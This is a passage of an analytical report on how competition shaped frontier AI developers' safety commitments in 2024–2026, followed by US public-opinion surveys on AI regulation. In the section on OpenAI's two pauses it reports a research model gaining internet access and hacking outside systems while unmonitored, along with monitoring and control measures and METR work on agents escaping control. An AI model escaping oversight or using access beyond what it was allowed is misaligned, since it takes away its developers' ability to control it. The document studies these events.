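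AI developers would also be reluctant to leave a large market, but they can adapt software to local rules more cheaply than a car maker can redesign an engine. A rule about how developers train a model would probably spread further than one about how they present it to users, since training a second model for one market costs far more than changing some settings.

Strict rules can also produce improvements that exist only on paper. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied what happened when a state tightened its emissions limits for cars already on the road. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rule changed. Owners could hardly have repaired so many cars that quickly, so inspectors probably adjusted the results.

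### How closely AI resembles these industries

AI companies' customers can see some kinds of harm much more easily than others. A business notices when a model gives its staff wrong answers, and competition should encourage developers to fix such errors, just as it encourages shops to keep their shelves full. A customer who wants a model with fewer safeguards is more like the owner of a polluting car, since other people may suffer the consequences. But visibility isn't always enough, since scientists still seem to have cut corners when they feared a rival, even though anyone can look up the quality scores in the Protein Data Bank.

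A serious AI accident would probably hurt every developer's reputation and might lead to rules for all of them. Chemical companies faced the same situation after Bhopal and responded by writing a code of conduct, which did not reduce their pollution. Nuclear operators have a duty to share the cost of an accident, but AI developers have no equivalent. Such a duty would give each developer a financial reason to watch the others, although it would work only if developers could pay their share.

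AI models also change much faster than reactors. An INPO team can return to a plant after a year or two and find mostly the same equipment, while an AI developer may have replaced the model that an evaluator tested a few months earlier. Evaluators would therefore need to follow a company's work continuously. Rapid change helps with everyday faults, because users find them within days and developers can correct them in the next version. But a bad judgment about the risk of a rare disaster can go unnoticed for years, as bad judgments can in the bond market.

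Inspecting AI developers is easier in one respect, because there are only a few at the frontier, compared with more than 11,000 testing stations in New York. But it is harder than inspecting a nuclear reactor, because a developer can quickly copy a model to another site, and there is less agreement about which test results should stop a release than the broad agreement among engineers about what makes a reactor dangerous. Inspectors would need access to the company's unreleased models as well as its buildings.

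The studies of emissions tests and credit ratings may apply more directly to third-party evaluators than to AI developers. If developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, a strict evaluator might lose business to a lenient one, and more competition among evaluators could make the tests worse. A regulator could reduce that risk by assigning evaluators to companies, or by paying them from a fee that every developer owes. It could also make the tests harder to manipulate. For newer cars in New York, a harder-to-manipulate emissions test was enough to remove the effect of competition.

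Competition between firms is the largest difference from the nuclear case. A frontier developer that delays a model for safety reasons can lose customers to a rival within weeks, a risk few nuclear utilities faced in 1979. INPO's methods might therefore need stronger penalties to work as well among AI companies.

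## What AI companies promised and what they did

Frontier developers have so far written most of their own safety rules and judged for themselves whether they were following them. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the major American developers promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to follow safety frameworks. Gallagher's group, the Midas Project, tracks when companies change or break these policies.

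| Developer | First framework | Main promise to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Until February 2026, to pause training if its safeguards fell behind |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | To halt work on a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified strong enough safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | To release a model with a dangerous capability only after an internal body accepts the case for its safety |
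| Meta | February 2025 | To stop developing a model that poses a critical risk |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | From August 2025, to withhold a model that lies more than half the time on a test of honesty |

Similar words in these documents can mean very different things. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can become Critical by letting the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic would reach its comparable threshold much earlier, when the pace of progress doubles. But OpenAI promises to stop at its threshold until it has specified safeguards, and Anthropic no longer makes a comparable promise.

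### How Anthropic replaced its promise to pause

Anthropic built its original policy around AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous. In the 2023 version, quoted by PC Gamer, it wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic left the levels above the third largely undefined, so it was never clear what the company would have to do to end a pause there.

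Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the duty to pause. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." What it now promises depends on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
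| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, because Anthropic would then have no clear lead and its competitors would not all have strong safeguards. The race models predict that firms will cut corners in this same situation.

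The promise to match careful competitors resembles the strategy that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back as long as it sees the other do the same. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a promise applies.

In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments," and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. Anthropic (2026) also said the reports would cover any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry, hoping that publicity would lead to better policy.

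Later revisions moved slightly back toward the old position. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective in July, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where none of its promises applies. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on December 2. Because this wording commits the company only to considering a pause, outsiders could not use it to show that the company had broken its word.

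### Whether competition explains the change

Anthropic itself named competition as a cause. In version 3.0, it attributes the rewrite to a "collective action problem." It argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive, whom Gallagher identifies as the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead." According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

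However, Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless competitors carried on, had "not yet arisen." It changed the policy in anticipation.

Anthropic also gave other reasons, including that its tests had left what it calls a "zone of ambiguity." Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time the studies finish.

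The federal government had also begun to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the world's most capable hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

Unclear tests are a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, and security requirements that no company can meet alone are a reason to expect a very long pause. A company without rivals could still have waited. It would have lost revenue and had to pay for the computing power it had ordered, but it would have kept its place at the frontier. Competition therefore seems necessary to explain why Anthropic gave up the promise. It doesn't fully explain the decision, because Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

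Gallagher quotes another argument for the change from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. New York's garages had a similar incentive to pass polluting cars because failing them meant losing business. A strict promise to pause may make a company less honest when it grades its own tests.

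Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers saw the change as a broken promise, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. He thinks blaming competitive pressure "oversimplifies the situation" but "doesn't seem wrong." Tegmark told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives," and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had always talked so much about safety.

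The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient," according to Gallagher. They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for large training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

Yet Anthropic was willing to lose business over other principles. Within weeks of refusing the Pentagon's terms, which lost it a customer, it gave up its promise to pause. Refusing one contract is much cheaper than halting the development of new models, on which the company's revenue depends.

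### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI made its safeguards conditional on its competitors' conduct, announcing that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this statement from Tegmark and others.

The framework sets stricter conditions than that sentence suggests. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's release happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are.

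The last condition would prevent OpenAI and a rival with an identical clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, because neither could have weaker safeguards than the other. But if a careless developer had no such rule, OpenAI could still lower its safeguards almost to that developer's level. The condition about overall risk offers limited protection, because the more dangerous the careless developer's system already is, the easier it is to argue that another one adds little risk.

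One justification for the clause does not depend on OpenAI's profits. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, blocking the same request at OpenAI may prevent little harm while inconveniencing honest users. This would justify relaxing safeguards against misuse, but the clause does not distinguish these from safeguards against a model that escapes OpenAI's control. It would not justify relaxing the second kind, because a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own models safer.

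In February 2025, Google DeepMind likewise wrote that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar protections. Anthropic's policy had included a comparable exception in a footnote since October 2024, so the promise it later removed was less absolute than many accounts of the removal imply.

OpenAI's clause still seems to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to severe risks. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it judged its newest model under the 2025 version. It had already promised a revision, and on September 28 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the new practices as unfinished. When OpenAI announced its new safeguards for that model in August, it tightened its requirements rather than invoke the clause.

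OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks covered by the framework in 2025. The company argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It still banned political manipulation under its other policies. OpenAI could have made this change without competitive pressure, but the change left it with one fewer test to complete before each release.

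### Testing against the clock

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its new framework shortly after these reports. In it, OpenAI says that it can now improve its models more often and with less training, so it needs automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases.

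Automation can speed up some tests without making them worse. It helps less with laboratory studies, or when experts need time to find unexpected abilities. Anthropic's laboratory trial shows that frequent releases can weaken testing even if nobody shortens a test, because the results may come only after the next model is released. Competition is a plausible reason for the frequent releases, but new training methods would probably have increased the pace anyway.

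Google's releases have also become very frequent. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Greater resources may partly explain this pace. Google credited an earlier Gemini 4 model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

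Gallagher describes several releases that seemed to conflict with a company's own framework:

- **OpenAI** rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026, but conceded in its safety report that its safeguards might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous, and that safeguards against a misbehaving model applied only if the model could also act independently for long periods.
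- **Google** released a new version of its Deep Think mode in the same month. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance, but at first it relied on those for the older model. It later told the Midas Project that it had done additional ones.
- **xAI** adopted its limit on lying in August 2025. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the same test. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

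OpenAI's framework supports the critics' position more than the company's. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the list of safeguards includes protection against misbehavior when the company uses the model widely in-house. The list does not limit this safeguard to models that can act independently for long periods, although the description of the risk beside it mentions that ability.

These cases suggest that companies tend to interpret unclear rules in favor of releasing a model. They are weaker evidence that competition is the reason, because a company without rivals would also want to avoid delay, and none of the companies said it had released a model early because of a competitor. In addition, the Midas Project looks for violations, so its list leaves out releases that followed the rules.

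### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped part of its work twice in 2026, each time after a model had gained access it should not have. On August 18, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The pause covered the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

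OpenAI had another reason to slow down, because early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical at cyberattacks. The framework required the company to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI suspended much of its work on Astra but continued with training and tests that met its new security requirements. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether those requirements were the safeguards the framework called for. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not.

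The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access.

The two pauses total about 25 days. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this "a fifth of the machine," but the figure covers only the work that OpenAI monitors. According to Fortune (2026), staff who receive an urgent alert must stop the training or test unless they can prove the alert false within 30 minutes.

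The commercial cost is harder to see. OpenAI's revenue grew strongly in the quarter that included the August pause and most of the September one. The company kept selling its existing models throughout, and on September 29 it presented many new products at its developer conference. A training delay reduces revenue only when it makes the next model late. OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat in the following two months, but price cuts and rivals' new models could also explain that.

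Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not follow its example. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic replied that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause. Anthropic's claim deserves some skepticism, since Axios also reported that every major AI company had recently disclosed cyber incidents. Both companies were already limiting some releases to selected partners and slowing others.

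This is the clearest case of a frontier developer stopping valuable work without a guarantee that others would do the same. It shows that a developer can pause for a few weeks after a serious incident despite competition. But the pauses were partly in OpenAI's own interest, because they protected it from another embarrassing and possibly expensive accident. Whether a company would stop for months because of a danger that had not yet harmed anyone remains untested.

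OpenAI may also have had an earlier chance to act. Basu describes a New York Times report that executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in July. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

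If the warnings covered this danger, the mistake was harder to excuse. Executives may have ignored them because of pressure to release models, or because they sincerely believed the models were too weak to do much harm. Monitoring was also expensive, which would have been a reason to put it off even without competitors.

On the day of the New York Times report, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced that the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions." Basu reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The round it reportedly closed in November fell short of both figures, though no evidence links the shortfall to the delay.

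Postponing the listing did not force OpenAI to slow its research, because private money was available. The delay may still have helped safety by sparing the company the demands of public shareholders. It also gave Anthropic the chance to list first, which some analysts had considered a major advantage. But OpenAI had ordinary financial reasons to wait, because it faced damaging headlines and its safety review was unfinished.

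### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic's original policy changed what the company built. For its third level of safeguards, which mainly protect against chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and a model's answers and block dangerous ones. It activated the safeguards in May 2025, although it was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold for them. Some other companies then introduced similar protections.

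Anthropic also loosened the standard in the same month. It dropped the requirement to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders, where previously it had exempted only the most capable insiders working for a state. It said the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users evading the safeguards, which doesn't require stealing a model. That is a reasonable argument about risk, but the timing made it easier for Anthropic to meet its standard.

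Anthropic's policy may also have prompted rivals to publish their own. OpenAI published its first framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed five months after that. Anthropic treats this as evidence for a race to the top, and the timing is consistent with that. However, governments were also asking for such policies, and publishing one did not delay any company's next model.

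Not every promise has weakened since then. Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 2027 to build an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met that goal in October 2026. Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission, the power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

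Most of these commitments cost money but did not threaten a company's competitive position. Anthropic says its third level of safeguards came at "reasonable costs." OpenAI's pauses cost more, but they were short. Companies mostly retreated from promises that could have stopped them for much longer or prevented a particular release. This pattern fits the view that competition limits how much a firm will give up for the sake of restraint, but leaves many less demanding precautions unaffected.

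Companies have also separated their voluntary promises from their legal duties. Gallagher reports that when California began to require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining that its voluntary framework goes beyond the law in places and uses different definitions. A company that may face fines for breaking a promise has good reason to promise less, even if it has no rivals.

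### Evidence that Anthropic would not publish

Competition also affects what companies tell the public. In August 2026, Anthropic let the third-party evaluator METR investigate how much AI was speeding up its research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data. METR accepted no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

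METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. When METR used models from all developers, it estimated only 1.4 times, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure.

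METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe in general terms what was missing.

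Companies were much less secretive in an earlier assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside the companies might escape their control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. Apart from a few exceptions noted in the report, they removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Developers therefore seem more willing to publish evidence about failures of control than about their methods for speeding up research, which a rival could copy.

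Anthropic's explanation can be read as commercial or as concerned with safety. Publishing the evidence could help rivals catch up, but it could also speed up the whole industry, which a company that wants the industry to pace itself should avoid. Readers cannot tell from the redactions alone which motive mattered more. In either case, Anthropic is withholding the evidence because other developers are racing, and the public cannot test a conclusion about a serious risk.

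The damage to trust between rivals is smaller. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome depends on whether each firm can see how fast the other is moving, and METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace. Rivals have to trust METR's judgment, but they do not need to know Anthropic's methods. The same concern has limited what Anthropic shares with its own employees. Since July, it has promised to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of nearly all staff as it had promised before, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

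Competition does not easily explain another gap that METR's work revealed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version of its risk report. There, Anthropic considered it "plausible" that its research was moving more than twice as fast, although it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely to be too high than too low.

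Admitting this doubt would have given rivals very little information, but it would have shown everyone else that the company might already have crossed its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher in May, when it thought Anthropic's first risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had invited these reviews and allowed METR to publish them, which is also evidence that it accepted some accountability.

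### A threshold crossed without a pause

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research at least twice in 2026. In July, it clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors kept overall progress steady. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule when they are about to trigger it.

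The revision postponed the decision only briefly. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change in Anthropic's investor documents from "may imminently meet" the threshold to having met it on November 10. The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

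Anthropic's original policy required it to pause if it crossed a threshold without the specified safeguards. Under the current policy, it plans to keep detailed records of its AI development, study its models' behavior more systematically and submit its risk reports to outside review. It would have to delay only if it had a clear lead, or if all its competitors with comparable models had contained the risk.

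Anthropic reported crossing the threshold once doing so no longer required it to stop, which supports Karnofsky's argument that a weaker promise produces more honest measurement. But METR's findings, published five days earlier, could also have led to the announcement, as could the risk of lawsuits, which a company that is selling shares can face if it hides important facts.

Eight days later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI's risks, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." It accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the organizers also cited the removal of the promise to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark, as well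 as people who want AI to develop faster. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported similar criticism from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute.

Anthropic's main answer to such criticism, given in its policy, is that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. Models of AI races only partly support that claim. In Gan's model, one firm that nearly stops still makes a catastrophe less likely, although a common rule reduces the risk far more. But the model treats all firms as equally good at safety research. If Anthropic is much better at that research than its rivals, and needs to stay at the frontier to do it, slowing down alone would help less and might do harm.

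The critics have the stronger evidence on what Anthropic promised, because the company removed a commitment that would have become relevant within nine months. It is harder to judge whether keeping that commitment would have reduced the danger. Anthropic also plans to publish proposals on how fast AI development should proceed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

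## What the public, AI workers and executives say in surveys

Sixty-six percent of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12% want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all want more. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but academic researchers got a similar result. In February and March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans.

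A common rule needs political support, and these majorities suggest it could get some. It is harder to tell which rule people want, what they would give up for it and whether it would affect their vote.

### How opinion has changed

In April 2025, 69% of 1,562 adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). When Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated the question in March 2026, 74% of 1,397 adults gave that answer. The rise is slightly larger than sampling error would usually produce.

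Answers to other repeated questions moved in the same direction. Two of the questions in the table come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the first, from a survey of 5,119 adults, and the polling firm SSRS reports the second, from a survey of 3,488.

| Opinion | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
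| The government is not doing enough to regulate the use of AI (Quinnipiac) | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 |
| There should be more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | 62%, 2024 | 67%, February 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37%, 2021 | 52%, June 2026 |

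The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. It was 53% in late September, after the summer's hacking incidents and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The incidents don't seem to have caused a sudden change in opinion.

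Comparisons between different polls are less reliable. In February, Pew found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a share of 64% in a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research center NORC. But the share was 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and only half in a September poll of voters, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). The answer options may explain some of the differences. For example, Pew's survey let people choose "not sure", and 16% did.

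### When safety has a price

Several pollsters have asked people to weigh safety against speed or against a lead over China:

- Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey.
- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll.
- Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research.
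- Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a Politico poll.

| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Support or oppose independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% to 9% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
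| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead, or looser ones | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind to reduce the risk | Divided |

People favor safety most readily when the only stated drawback is slower development. The Fox News question mentions China but doesn't say that a careful approach would mean losing the race. Support seems to weaken when a question does say so. In the Politico poll, respondents were divided over slowing down even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. An older survey by the America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, also found that the threat of Chinese leadership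 weakened support for restrictions, although only a minority still favored rapid development.

Gallup's result is more convincing because a preference for speed would have better suited the partner that paid for the survey. That partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. A March 2026 poll in which AI safeguards were more popular than leading China is less convincing because the result suited its sponsor. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, notes that the sponsor was a coalition of artists whose work AI threatens.

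Many people want both AI safety and a US lead in AI. In Pew Research Center's June survey (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. In the AP-NORC survey, which asked people to rate several goals, about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

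Respondents to the questions in the table chose between safety and national goals. They didn't have to consider giving up anything of their own, such as a more capable chatbot or pension growth.

### Which rules people want

Public support for AI rules is highest for testing and openness. In a June 2026 Verasight poll of 1,690 adults, 89% wanted companies to publish the results of their safety tests, and the same share wanted an independent review of the most powerful systems before release (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). 80% would let the federal government block a risky system.

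Support for a pause depends heavily on how the question is asked. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter rules, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. In a September 2026 poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams, more than two-thirds of likely voters agreed with a proposal by two members of Congress to halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligent AI. But when Quinnipiac offered four options the same month, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

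These results are compatible, because someone who would rather slow AI development than stop it may still agree to a pause if the only alternative is to reject it. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates stronger AI rules, reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

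Respondents therefore mostly want rules in general, and they prefer independent checks to a complete stop. The 89% support for a review does not amount to support for any particular bill. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 53% of adults said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI, and few of them can have had a view on which tests a model should pass.

People also want rules for reasons that have little to do with competition between developers. In the AP-NORC survey, protecting workers was about as high a priority as human control. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. A law requiring developers to test for loss of control would leave much of this concern unaddressed.

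It is also unclear whom the public would trust to enforce the rules. Besides doubting the government, about six in ten people in Pew's February survey lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Navigator found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and industry, which suggests that third-party evaluators could be popular if they were independent enough.

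### Voting and everyday use

Most people call AI regulation urgent when a pollster asks only about AI. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But Navigator found that Americans considered AI a lower priority than inflation and the economy. A candidate may therefore lose few votes by opposing an AI rule that most voters support.

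Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Data centers have featured in major election campaigns, but opposition to them is largely about local effects. In March, Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans would oppose an AI data center in their community. Of those, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use.

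People also use AI despite their worries. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, although Pew changed the question slightly. Adults under 30 are especially likely to use AI, yet 48% of them expect it to harm society, compared with 37% of adults aged 50 or older.

People who keep using chatbots may still be sincerely worried about AI. One person who gives up a chatbot loses something useful and barely affects the industry, much like a firm that slows down alone. But their continued use means that public concern has not yet driven many customers away, so it gives a single firm little commercial reason to hold back.

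### Attitudes in other countries

Opinion elsewhere is often more favorable to AI. Across the countries covered by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. According to the previous year's report, 83% of respondents in China saw more benefits than drawbacks in 2024, compared with 39% in the United States. The polling company Ipsos collected those answers online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban, educated and wealthy than China's population as a whole.

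People can be optimistic about AI and still want it regulated. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China, and 70% thought AI needed regulation. The University of Melbourne ran the study with KPMG, a consultancy that sells advice on managing AI.

### Surveys of AI researchers

American AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public, but they want regulation about as much. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew surveyed 1,013 experts drawn from authors and speakers at AI conferences. Of these experts, 56% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, compared with 58% of the public.

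Experts disagree more about speed. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. Yet 70% thought that research on AI safety should have a higher priority. The researchers answered in late 2023, so many may have changed their minds since. Both surveys also include many academics, whose views may differ from those of people who work at a frontier developer and own shares in it.

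### What open letters can show

On July 28, 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

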